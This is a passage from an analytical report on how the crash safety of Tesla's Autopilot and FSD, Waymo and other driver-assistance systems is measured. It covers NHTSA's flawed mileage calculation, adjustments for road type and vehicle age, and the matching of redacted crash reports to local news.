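| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the first reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
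| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's result. Dividing 86 by 64.8 gives 1.33 crashes per million miles, and dividing 192 by 235.9 gives 0.81, a drop of 39 percent.

Of the 86 crashes that happened before Autosteer was installed, 18 involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no miles before installation. NHTSA apparently assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither mileage reading already had Autosteer when customers got them, but three of those cars had crashed before receiving it. By Whitfield's count, 28,904 of the cars had been on the road before installation, about twice as many as NHTSA's footnote implied, and NHTSA had counted miles from that period for only about half of them.

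Among the 8,881 cars with a gap, the missing distance was 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted, or roughly 59 million miles. Whitfield found most of it in cars with very little recorded mileage before the installation. Tesla had typically logged one early reading and then nothing until after the update. (The spreadsheet also contained plain slips. For 11 cars with no latest reading, NHTSA subtracted the first reading after installation from zero and so gave them negative mileage, though the amounts were too small to matter.)

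Whitfield's totals for the 14,595 cars that had both readings give a rough test of how much the gap matters. If all the missing miles were driven after the installation, the crash rate of these cars fell by 41 percent. If they were all driven before it, the rate rose by about 70 percent. If they were split evenly, it rose by 4 percent. The data can't show which of these is closest to the truth, so NHTSA had no basis for reporting a drop of almost 40 percent.

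### Why the subset doesn't prove the opposite

Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings, 13 percent of the total, had complete mileage for both periods. Their rate of airbag crashes rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Using a statistical model that accounted for mileage, Whitfield estimated that the odds of an airbag crash in these cars were 2.4 times higher after Autosteer, with a 95 percent interval from 1.57 to 3.8.

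It would be a mistake to replace "Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent" with "Autosteer raised them by 59 percent", because the increase is based on just 32 crashes before Autosteer and 64 after. A standard 95 percent interval runs from a 4 percent rise to a rise of about 140 percent, so chance alone could account for most of the increase.

The subset also looks unusual. Once its cars had Autosteer, they had 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for the other three groups in the table combined. All four groups had Autosteer by then, so something else must explain why this subset's rate was nearly twice as high. It could be who owned the cars, where the cars were driven or how Tesla recorded the data.

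Wrecked cars also distort the comparison. The data left out cars scrapped before Autosteer became available, because they never received it, but included cars wrecked afterwards. This makes the "before" rate too low and Autosteer look worse than it was. Whitfield found it remarkable that 83 of the 86 cars whose airbags had deployed in a crash before Autosteer went back on the road and were driven further with it, as one would expect if the data left out cars that were beyond repair.

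The model also gave an odd result, in which cars that covered more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash. One innocent explanation is that a crashed car spends weeks in a repair shop and adds no miles, but Whitfield acknowledged that the records might be too inaccurate to use. The report says its author is "not in a position to judge the trustworthiness of the data".

At least one distortion favors Autosteer. Tesla introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, and some of the "before" miles came from a time when the cars had neither. *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* (Niedermeyer, 2019) reports that IIHS had found that these features reduce frontal collisions by 40 percent. Part of any real improvement might therefore come from these features rather than Autosteer. NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot. Whitfield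 suggested a better design that would have followed Teslas of the same models and years that never got Autopilot and used the odometer reading at each crash.

### The replies

NHTSA said it was reviewing Whitfield's report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate, according to Claims Journal (2019). Whitfield had earlier invited the investigator and the reviewer of the original report to discuss the findings, but neither responded.

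In a statement printed in Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds*, Tesla objected that Whitfield had "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles". It added that the analysis covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. Tesla also pointed out that NHTSA had found no defect, and that its own figures for the second half of 2018, covering roughly two billion miles, showed fewer accidents with Autopilot on.

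The objection about the subset is fair when applied to the 59 percent increase. It doesn't support the 40 percent drop, since Whitfield excluded the other cars because they lacked the mileage that NHTSA's calculation needed. Later fleet data couldn't supply those missing readings from 2016.

Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, sided with Tesla at the time. He couldn't follow Whitfield's reasons for excluding most of the cars and trusted NHTSA over what looked like a one-man firm. Niedermeyer considered the claim "definitively debunked" and wondered whether agency staff had colluded with Tesla, though the spreadsheet contains no evidence of that. Smith gave a more plausible explanation in an interview quoted by Claims Journal, describing an overworked agency whose "back of the envelope calculation" had taken on more significance than anyone intended.

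### Errors that only Tesla could find

By then Tesla was publishing its own quarterly crash rates, and outsiders had no spreadsheet to check them against. In January 2023, Tesla removed faulty crash and mileage records from its old reports and took the original figures off its site. Goodall used Internet Archive copies of the page to date the change to between January 5 and January 8 and to recover the old non-Autopilot figures.

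Tesla had published only the number of miles per crash, not the miles and crashes separately, so readers couldn't see how much each correction contributed. They could still infer something from the direction of the changes, because deleting crashes lowers a crash rate and deleting miles raises it. For July to September 2019, the Autopilot rate rose from 23.0 to 26.0 crashes per 100 million miles. Unless Tesla also moved crashes or miles from one category to another, it must have deleted at least 11 percent of that quarter's Autopilot mileage. In five quarters of 2020 and 2021, the rate fell by about a tenth, so by the same reasoning Tesla must have deleted at least a tenth of the crashes.

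The figure for mid-2019 had been on Tesla's website for more than three years. Tesla deserves some credit for finding and disclosing the errors, even if the correction mostly made Autopilot look better. But people outside the company couldn't detect the 11 percent error in the mileage, and they still can't detect any that remain. Whitfield could find NHTSA's mistake only because the lawsuit had produced a record for every car.

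### Who publishes mileage now

Waymo publishes the most. Its safety page lists the miles its taxis have driven without a human driver in each urban area, and Waymo's figures at the end of 2025 and Waymo's figures six months later show how quickly the totals grow:

| Driverless miles, in millions | Through December 2025 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 |
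| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | not listed | 8.6 |
| Total | 170.7 | 271.3 |

The breakdown matters because some cities have more crashes per mile than others, and Phoenix's share of the total fell from 40 to 34 percent in half a year. Since late 2024 Waymo has also let researchers download its mileage for map squares of roughly a square kilometre each, along with its crash data, which made the IIHS study of its taxis possible. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, says that to their knowledge no other operator of driverless cars had published both kinds of data by December 2025. They all work for Waymo, so they have an interest in the comparison, but a rival that had published both could easily disprove the claim by pointing to its figures.

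Waymo's mileage figures still come from Waymo. They can be partly checked in California, where robotaxi companies must file trip data with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) used those filings to report, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that nearly half of Waymo's miles there now carry no passenger. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only" but defines them as miles without a human driver, which would include empty trips. An empty taxi can injure people outside it but has nobody inside to get hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person on board. Waymo's injury rate per mile would therefore be somewhat lower than that of human drivers even if its cars had the same collisions.

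Tesla publishes twelve-month totals of FSD's miles and collisions, a clear improvement on the old quarterly ratios. But a total for the United States and Canada doesn't show how much of the driving took place in Phoenix, or in Toronto in January, so researchers can't match it to local police data the way they can match Waymo's mileage.

The federal mileage estimates Tesla uses for its human benchmark also lag. When Tesla described its method, the newest available estimate covered 2023, so Tesla was comparing recent FSD driving with human driving from about two years earlier.

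Most other carmakers publish little or nothing about how far customers drive with driver assistance on, although some collect mileage and have shared it for research. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, studied driver assistance using mileage that several manufacturers had pooled. The cars themselves transmitted some of this data, and some came from dealers, who can note the odometer reading when a car comes in for service. A pooled study can help show whether a type of equipment works, but it is less useful for checking one company's advertising.

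### Estimating the missing miles

When a company publishes a running total, outsiders can subtract an old figure from a new one to get the miles driven in between. The result can be wrong if the two totals cover different areas. Waymo's total grew by 100.6 million miles in the first half of 2026, but the later total includes Atlanta and the earlier one doesn't. The four areas in both totals account for 92.0 million of those miles, and Atlanta accounts for the other 8.6 million. Some of Atlanta's miles may have been driven before January, so the true figure for the half-year is between 92.0 million and 100.6 million. The uncertainty is under 10 percent, which is very good for this kind of work.

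If a carmaker doesn't publish mileage, outsiders have to estimate it by multiplying guesses. A company might have 400,000 to 500,000 cars with a driver-assistance system, whose owners drive 10,000 to 13,000 miles a year and use the system for 10 to 30 percent of that distance. The low guesses give 400 million miles a year and the high ones give 1.95 billion. If the company reported 100 crashes that year, its rate would be between 0.05 and 0.25 per million miles. None of the three ranges is especially wide, but together they produce a nearly fivefold difference, larger than most of the safety advantages that companies advertise. Most of that difference comes from how much people use the system, which is what outsiders know least about.

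Some researchers avoid the need for mileage with a method called induced exposure. They count a type of crash that the technology shouldn't affect and use that count as a stand-in for distance. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists that used crashes in which the car was hit from behind. Suppose cars with the braking system hit 60 pedestrians, cars without it hit 100, and each group was rear-ended 1,000 times. The equal rear-end counts suggest that both groups drove equally far, so the system seems to have prevented 40 percent of pedestrian crashes.

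The method gives the wrong result if the technology also affects the stand-in. A larger study that had mileage data found that cars with automatic braking may get rear-ended slightly less often. If the difference were 10 percent in this example, the equipped cars would have driven 11 percent farther than estimated, and the real reduction would be 46 percent.

The problem is worse for driverless cars, because the software controls everything the car does and could affect every type of crash. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 57 million miles of Waymo's driving, found that Waymo's rear-end crashes happened in notably different ways from those of human-driven cars. Scanlon and colleagues counted nearly 20 studies over the past decade that compared automated driving with a benchmark, and all measured the amount of driving in miles.

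## Adjusting for road, vehicle and driver

Even when crashes and miles are counted accurately, a group that drives mostly on highways, owns newer cars or includes few teenagers will crash less, whatever software it uses. Statisticians call a difference between two groups a confounder if it also affects the outcome, here the crash rate.

### Road type

Suppose people crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2 times per million on other roads, and a driver-assistance system makes no difference on either. Its users switch it on mostly on highways, which account for 90 percent of its miles but only 30 percent of the miles that people drive themselves. The overall rates per million miles are then

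$$\text{system}=0.9\times0.5+0.1\times2=0.65\qquad\text{manual}=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times2=1.55$$

The rate ratio is 0.42, so the maker can advertise 58 percent fewer crashes for a system that hasn't prevented any. Even a system that raised the crash rate by 20 percent on both types of road would have an overall rate of 0.78, half the manual rate.

Researchers can adjust for road type by comparing crash rates on each type of road separately, or by recalculating both overall rates for the same mix of roads. Both methods require crash counts and miles driven for each road type, which Tesla's Autopilot reports did not include.

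### Goodall's correction for Autopilot

Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, tried to make the correction anyway in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). The paper uses Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 and takes the missing numbers from other studies.

The road mix came from an unpublished MIT study, which had recorded 323,384 miles in 28 cars by 2018, including 25 Teslas with Autopilot. The drivers drove 93 percent of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, but only 30 percent of their manual miles.

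Goodall estimated the difference in risk between freeways and other roads from SHRP 2, a study that recorded about 3,500 volunteers driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Counting only crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, the volunteers had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, a rate 2.01 times as high.

Call the published crash rate *r*, the share of miles on freeways *p* and the risk factor *k*, here 2.01. The published rate is a weighted average of the freeway rate *f* and the rate elsewhere, *kf*, so

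$$r=pf+(1-p)kf\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad f=\frac{r}{p+k(1-p)}$$

The second step recombines the two rates using the national road mix, which in SHRP 2 was 28 percent freeway:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}}=0.28f+0.72kf$$

(Goodall's own notation is more general and can handle any number of road types or age groups.)

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. The first formula splits this into 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere, and the second combines them into 38.6. The rate for manual driving with active safety features rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because its road mix was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage drops from 51 to 22 percent.

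Averaged over all eleven quarters, the correction reduces Autopilot's crash advantage over manual driving from 43 to 10 percent. The corrected results vary a lot by quarter. Autopilot had 32 percent fewer crashes than manual driving in early 2020 but 9 percent more in late 2019.

Goodall then adjusted for age, using a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners. Fewer than 1 percent of them were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. Reweighting to match the national age mix raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent. The adjustment doesn't affect the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall applied the same owner ages to both. It would matter in a comparison with American drivers in general, but Goodall considered that comparison impossible because Tesla had defined its crashes too vaguely.

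### How much depends on one borrowed number

Goodall lists five assumptions. One is that driving around Boston, where MIT collected much of its data, resembles Tesla driving elsewhere. Another is that all roads with limits of 55 mph or more are freeways, though some are not. A third is that Tesla drivers face the same risks as others on the same type of road, although they may drive in heavier traffic. The two most important are that SHRP 2's crashes match the ones Tesla counted and that the factor of 2.01 applies to Teslas.

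That factor can be checked against SHRP 2's airbag crashes, which are closer to Tesla's definition and were slightly more frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26). Using this ratio would have raised Autopilot's average advantage from 10 percent to 47 percent. But the airbag rates come from only about ten crashes, so Goodall had good reason to prefer the larger category.

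In data Tesla has since published, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it in 2025. If that ratio had applied in Goodall's period, Autopilot would have had about a third more crashes than manual driving. Goodall's 10 percent figure therefore shows that highway driving could account for most of the published gap, but it is a poor estimate of Autopilot's own effect on crashes.

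Goodall also used crash figures from before Tesla's January 2023 revision, and the later figures favor Autopilot more. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022 and one per 1.40 million without it, a 3.5-fold advantage, and called its data "incontrovertible". Goodall's road correction would reduce that advantage to about 2.2-fold, and the correction based on Tesla's own factor would reduce it to about 1.5-fold, if the road mix of 2018 still applied.

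### Tesla's figures by road type

Tesla took years to publish the breakdown that Goodall needed. In April 2023 its annual Impact Report gave 0.18 crashes per million miles for Autopilot ("mostly highway") and 0.31 for FSD off the highway, according to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023). The rates for human drivers still covered all roads, so the comparison overstated Autopilot's relative safety and understated FSD's.

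The quarterly Autopilot reports kept the old format into 2025. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it for the third quarter of that year, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The FSD figures of November 2025 did separate highways from other roads. Koopman calculated from them that cars on FSD went 1.8 times as far between major collisions on highways as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But Koopman found Tesla's definition of a highway unclear. In the United States, the word can mean an interstate or a rural state road, whose fatality rates can differ by a factor of five or more.

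Tesla's European dossier is clearer. It defines highways as limited-access roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and it divides the rest into three classes. These are the North American figures for January to October 2025, comparing FSD on cars with Tesla's newer computer with manual driving with active safety features:

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Rate ratio |
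|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

This table makes it possible to adjust for road type without borrowing a risk factor from elsewhere. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, its four rates would combine to 0.262 major collisions per million miles instead of 0.200. The ratio of FSD's rate to the manual rate would rise from 0.39 to 0.52, reducing FSD's advantage from 61 to 48 percent. Road type therefore explains some, but not most, of FSD's lead over manually driven Teslas.

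### Older cars in the national average

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Koopman told Reuters that comparing the two was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. Carmakers across the industry have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring since the average vehicle was built, so almost any new car will compare well with the national average.

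In March 2026, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS that studies insurance claims, compared Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 with and without these features. Automatic emergency braking alone was associated with 13 percent fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Combining several features cut claims by up to 39 percent, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). The fullest package also included lane departure prevention and automatic braking in reverse, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*. A car with 39 percent fewer claims could be called 1.6 times safer than one without the features, but many insurance claims are for bumps too minor to set off an airbag.

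Tesla tries to account for vehicle age by comparing FSD with its own oldest cars, mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles without active safety features. Tesla calls these the closest match to the average vehicle on the road. Cars using FSD have 71 to 90 percent fewer major collisions than these older cars, depending on the type of road. But newer Teslas driven manually also have 57 percent fewer, so much of that reduction comes from having a newer Tesla, whether or not FSD is on.

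A better benchmark would be recent cars from other makers at a similar price. Price matters because, as Goodall points out, highly educated, middle-aged people are more likely to buy luxury cars and also crash less than average. Researchers would need data on crashes of the same severity for each model and model year, the miles those cars drove, their safety equipment, and the age and location of their drivers.

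Most of this data exists. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, combined police reports from 17 states with equipment lists that carmakers supplied for individual cars, odometer readings from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, and the age and sex of insured drivers. With similar data, researchers could tell buyers whether a Tesla crashes less than its competitors. To judge FSD itself, researchers would also need to know when it was on, which only Tesla can tell them.

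### Drivers choose when to switch it on

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas removes much of the difference in vehicle age and price, but not all of it. The FSD group in the European dossier includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, so it must include nearly the whole fleet. The FSD cars are therefore newer on average. Their owners may differ too, since they chose to pay for the system.

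The same driver can use FSD on an easy stretch and take over on a difficult one, which is harder to adjust for. Reuters notes research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, and both carry extra risk. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive when it is hard to see.

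Selective use can make a useless system look good even on a single type of road. Suppose people drive 100 million highway miles, of which 80 million are easy, with 0.1 crashes per million miles, and 20 million are hard, with 0.6. Drivers use a system that has no effect on crashes for 10 million of these miles, 9.5 million of them easy. The crash rate is 0.125 per million miles with the system and 0.208 without it, so the system seems to prevent 40 percent of crashes. In Tesla's data, FSD's advantage on highways is 45 percent. The example assumes that hard miles are six times as dangerous and that drivers are very selective, so it doesn't show that selective use explains Tesla's result. But comparing only highway miles doesn't rule out that explanation.

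When drivers use the system for easy miles, the remaining manual miles are also harder on average, though this effect is small for Tesla. FSD covers roughly an eighth of the miles that Teslas drive in North America. Even if those miles had been risk-free, removing them would have raised the manual crash rate by only about 15 percent. Most of any bias must therefore come from FSD's own miles being easier than average.

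Tesla acknowledges much of this in its dossier, saying that the fleet studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that drivers' choices could therefore bias the comparison. It describes the results as "observational associations", not as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tesla is less careful when explaining its public safety figures, where it calls the benefit "clear and undeniable".

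The dossier also cites European tests in which Tesla's own staff drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a major or minor collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. This adds little to the crash statistics, because manually driven Teslas in North America would be expected to have only 0.4 major collisions over that distance.

### Designs that would reduce the bias

Tesla could match each stretch driven on FSD with manual driving on the same road, at the same hour and in the same weather, but it says it can't currently break down its whole fleet's data this way. Researchers have made this kind of comparison on a smaller scale with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free highway system. A study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites found less hard braking with the system on than in manual driving under similar conditions. Matching can't remove every difference between the two kinds of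 driving, because a driver may take over after noticing something the data don't record, such as a truck weaving ahead.

Another approach is to ignore when the system was on and compare all the driving of cars that have it with all the driving of similar cars that don't. Drivers then can't skew the comparison by turning the system off when driving is harder. But the system's effect becomes much harder to detect. If a system halves the crash rate while it is on, but drivers use it for 20 percent of their highway miles, the cars that have it will have only 10 percent fewer highway crashes.

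Drivers vary widely in how much they use driver-assistance systems. In one study cited by Cicchino, drivers with Volvo's system used it for between 0.2 and 65 percent of their miles on limited-access roads. In 28 percent of GM cars with Super Cruise, the owners never used it.

The best design would be a randomized experiment. Tesla could give a free trial of FSD to randomly chosen owners and compare their rate of major collisions, across all their driving, with that of owners who weren't chosen. If the chosen owners used FSD for 30 percent of their miles and it halved major collisions on those miles, a rough calculation suggests that Tesla would need about half a million cars in each group for three months to detect the difference reliably. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

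### What IIHS and HLDI found

The insurer-funded institutes have mostly compared cars with and without a given system. Cicchino studied 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues, which could have ProPILOT Assist, and 2013 to 2017 BMWs and Minis, some of which had Driving Assistant Plus. Both are Level 2 systems designed for highways. Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2022 and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. The analysis included only crashes that such systems might prevent, in which a car hit the one ahead or drifted out of its lane, and began with those on limited-access roads.

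Nissan Rogues with both ProPILOT Assist and automatic emergency braking initially appeared to hit the car ahead 26 percent less often than those with only automatic emergency braking (rate ratio 0.74, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.00). Rogues with ProPILOT Assist also appeared to drift out of their lane 25 percent less often than those with only lane departure prevention (0.75, 0.56 to 1.00).

Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people rarely use ProPILOT Assist. The difference grew, to 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes and 31 percent fewer lane-departure crashes. It should have mostly disappeared if the system were preventing the crashes, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

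According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43 percent fewer lane departures on limited-access roads in the dark than those with lane departure prevention alone, but they were also more likely to have the better of two headlight packages. The headlights may explain part of the difference. They can't explain all of it, because better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 percent. Cicchino also couldn't separate mileage by road type. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on highways, the study would have overstated the system's benefit on slow roads and understated it on fast ones.

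The BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus had 11 percent fewer lane departures than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the interval ran from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. A study with a range that wide could not reliably detect a 10 percent benefit, like the one in the example above. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that these systems prevent crashes, but the results don't rule out a benefit.

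HLDI had studied the same cars using insurance claims. Its first study of ProPILOT Assist, HLDI (2019), found early evidence that the system was preventing crashes, but a larger study in 2021 didn't confirm it. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding ProPILOT Assist didn't reduce claims further.

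The reduction for the BMWs and Minis was 13 percent with warning and braking, and 25 percent when adaptive cruise control was added. The larger reduction may not be due to the cruise control, since cars that had it also had a better emergency braking system. Driving Assistant Plus, which also keeps the car centered in its lane, brought no further improvement. The study covered nearly 6 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year), including about 120,000 for cars with Driving Assistant Plus, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Benefits from advanced driver assistance systems are growing*.

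IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". Koopman uses the institute's conclusion to argue against FSD, but this goes beyond the evidence. The Nissan and BMW systems are early designs for highways, while FSD also drives on city streets, where most crashes happen.

IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) reported HLDI's study of the first version of Tesla's Autopilot. HLDI compared insurance claims for the same generation of Model S before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot in October 2015. It measured exposure in insured vehicle years, so its result, unlike NHTSA's "almost 40 percent", didn't depend on odometer readings. Claims for damage to the Tesla fell by 13 percent, but claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property didn't change.

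The "before" period was only nine months, and HLDI couldn't tell which owners had bought Autopilot or whether it was on during a crash. Matt Moore, a senior vice president at HLDI, said the institute needed more data on how many Teslas had the system and how often their owners used it.

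## Tracing single crashes through redacted reports, local news and court files

Even a carefully adjusted crash rate can't show what a car did in the seconds before a particular crash. NHTSA's crash reports include a narrative field for this, but Tesla keeps it secret in nearly every report it files on driver assistance. Reporters have had to reconstruct crashes from police statements, court exhibits, data from wrecked cars' computers and accounts from former employees.

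### What Tesla withholds

Tesla asks NHTSA to black out three fields in its driver-assistance crash reports: the narrative, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions the company designed it for. Without the software version, nobody outside can tell whether a crash involved Autopilot or FSD. The design-domain field would show whether the car had let its driver use the system somewhere unsuitable.

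According to Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms*, the narrative is redacted in all but two of Tesla's 3,953 reports. One of those two narratives is blank. In the other, about a 2023 crash in Onamia, Minnesota, Tesla wrote that it had filed the report by mistake and that its system wasn't involved. Electrek concludes that Tesla publishes narratives when they look good and hides them when they don't, but one report filed in error is weak evidence for that.

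General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives, according to Lambert. But Tesla files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, so most reports in the public file have no narrative.

The legal ground for redaction is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold confidential business information. Tesla cited it in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter about material NHTSA had requested on 22 crashes. In another submission, Tesla argued that disclosure might reveal how it finds and examines incidents and how its software works.

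The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 to get the hidden fields. In June 2025, Tesla asked the judge to reject the request because competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. Rivals might even work out how many crashes involved each version, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Safety researchers would want to use the data for the same analysis.

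In March 2026, the judge ruled mostly in Tesla's favor. NHTSA may keep Tesla's narratives and version data secret, but it had not justified withholding the operating-area field or information from other manufacturers, according to the summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that NHTSA had not shown what harm releasing the operating-area data would do. The judge thought the drivers' privacy interest in the exact crash locations was slight but wanted more information before deciding.

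The Post pointed out that any owner can read the software version on the car's screen. The judge answered that one owner's data point is different from a table covering many cars. The judge also gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests and Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this, which helped Tesla keep the fields closed.

NHTSA's own investigators can read the full reports, so the redactions keep the information from the public and not from the regulator.

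In 2026, after months as the only operator of automated vehicles to hide its crash narratives, Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes that its robotaxis in Austin had between July 2025 and March 2026. They show how each crash happened, which the count alone did not. About half of the crashes seem not to have been the system's fault, whereas Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* says that most were not. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually from behind while it was stopped, and in one, a dog ran into it. In the other eight, the Tesla hit something, such as a chain, a pole or a trailer hitch, and a remote operator was driving in two of those.

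### Matching a report to a news story

Since September 2026, Lambert has been searching the local press for fatal crashes that match the redacted reports on cars Tesla sells. The public file still includes the city, state, month, vehicle model, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day.

Tesla logs the crash time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so Lambert converts it to local time before comparing it with the time police gave. The city, the vehicle and the death must also match, and no other crash that month may fit. Lambert then asks the investigating police for their records, partly to learn whether Tesla gave them its raw data or only its own interpretation.

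By mid-October Lambert listed nine confirmed cases, all of which police and local media had reported without mentioning driver assistance. The one in Moraine, Ohio, shows the method well:

| | Tesla's report to NHTSA | Police and local press |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Moraine, Ohio | Germantown Pike and Hemple Road, Moraine |
| Date | July 2025 | July 23, 2025 |
| Time | 00:09 UTC | About 8:15 p.m. |
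| Vehicle | 2024 Tesla Model X | "A sedan" |
| Other party | Motorcycle | Three-wheeled motorcycle |
| Outcome | Death | Leonidas Davis, 55, died at the scene |
| Driver assistance | "Verified Engaged" | Not mentioned |

Ohio is four hours behind UTC in July, so 00:09 is 8:09 p.m. the previous evening, six minutes from the police estimate. Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month. Only the vehicle doesn't fit well, since a Model X is an SUV, but early reports often get such details wrong.

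Tesla also told NHTSA that the car was going 49 mph and that the company has the event data recorder's file, other telemetry, video and the police report. Electrek has asked the Moraine police for the crash report and the video. Until those or similar records arrive, calling the match "confirmed" is a bit strong, though it would take quite a coincidence for it to be wrong.

### How a match can go wrong

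The chance that an unrelated crash will match a redacted report depends mostly on the size of the town, so the same match is much stronger evidence in a small town than in Houston. The public file gives the time of the crash but hides the day, so a reporter has to consider every day of the month. If a city has 24 fatal crashes a month, spread evenly around the clock, and the reporter accepts any crash within 15 minutes of Tesla's time, that half-hour window covers 1/48 of the day and will include an average of 0.5 unrelated crashes. In a town with one fatal crash every two months, the average is about 0.01. Checking the vehicle and the type of collision rules out more unrelated crashes.

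Some of Lambert's matches are weaker than the Moraine one. For a crash near Vinemont, Alabama, Electrek converted 02:09 UTC to 8:09 p.m., which falls within the troopers' estimate of roughly 7:40 to 8:46 p.m. That conversion is correct in winter, when Alabama is six hours behind UTC, but in summer the difference is five hours and the crash would have happened at 9:09, outside the window. For a crash in Pattonsburg, Missouri, Electrek said the converted time of about 3 p.m. agreed with when troopers were working at the scene, which is not quite the same as the time of the crash. But the filing also named the state patrol as the investigating agency, and there was no other fatal Tesla crash on that stretch of interstate that month.

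The rule that only one crash may fit a redacted report works only if the reporter knows about every candidate, and local papers miss some crashes or leave out the make of the car. For fatal crashes, the federal count, FARS, could supply the missing cases and makes once the year's file is out.

First accounts can also be badly wrong. After a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing two men, local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined the steering wheel and the event data recorder and reported that both front seats had been occupied (NTSB, 2021). A reporter who had relied on the police account to match the crash to a redacted report would have started with false information.

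The best evidence for the method comes from a fatal Tesla crash in Vineland, New Jersey. Lambert found the crash in the news, noticed that it was missing from the federal file, and then saw it appear in the next release. This is more convincing than a match found by working backwards from a federal entry, because Lambert had identified the crash before it was in the file.

The Vineland case also shows that a crash can be missing from the file for a while. The delay can last months. A fatal crash on November 28, 2023, was reported to NHTSA under the crash reporting order only on June 27, 2024, according to an NHTSA letter about FSD in poor visibility. The order sets deadlines in days, but the clock starts only when the company has notice of the crash.

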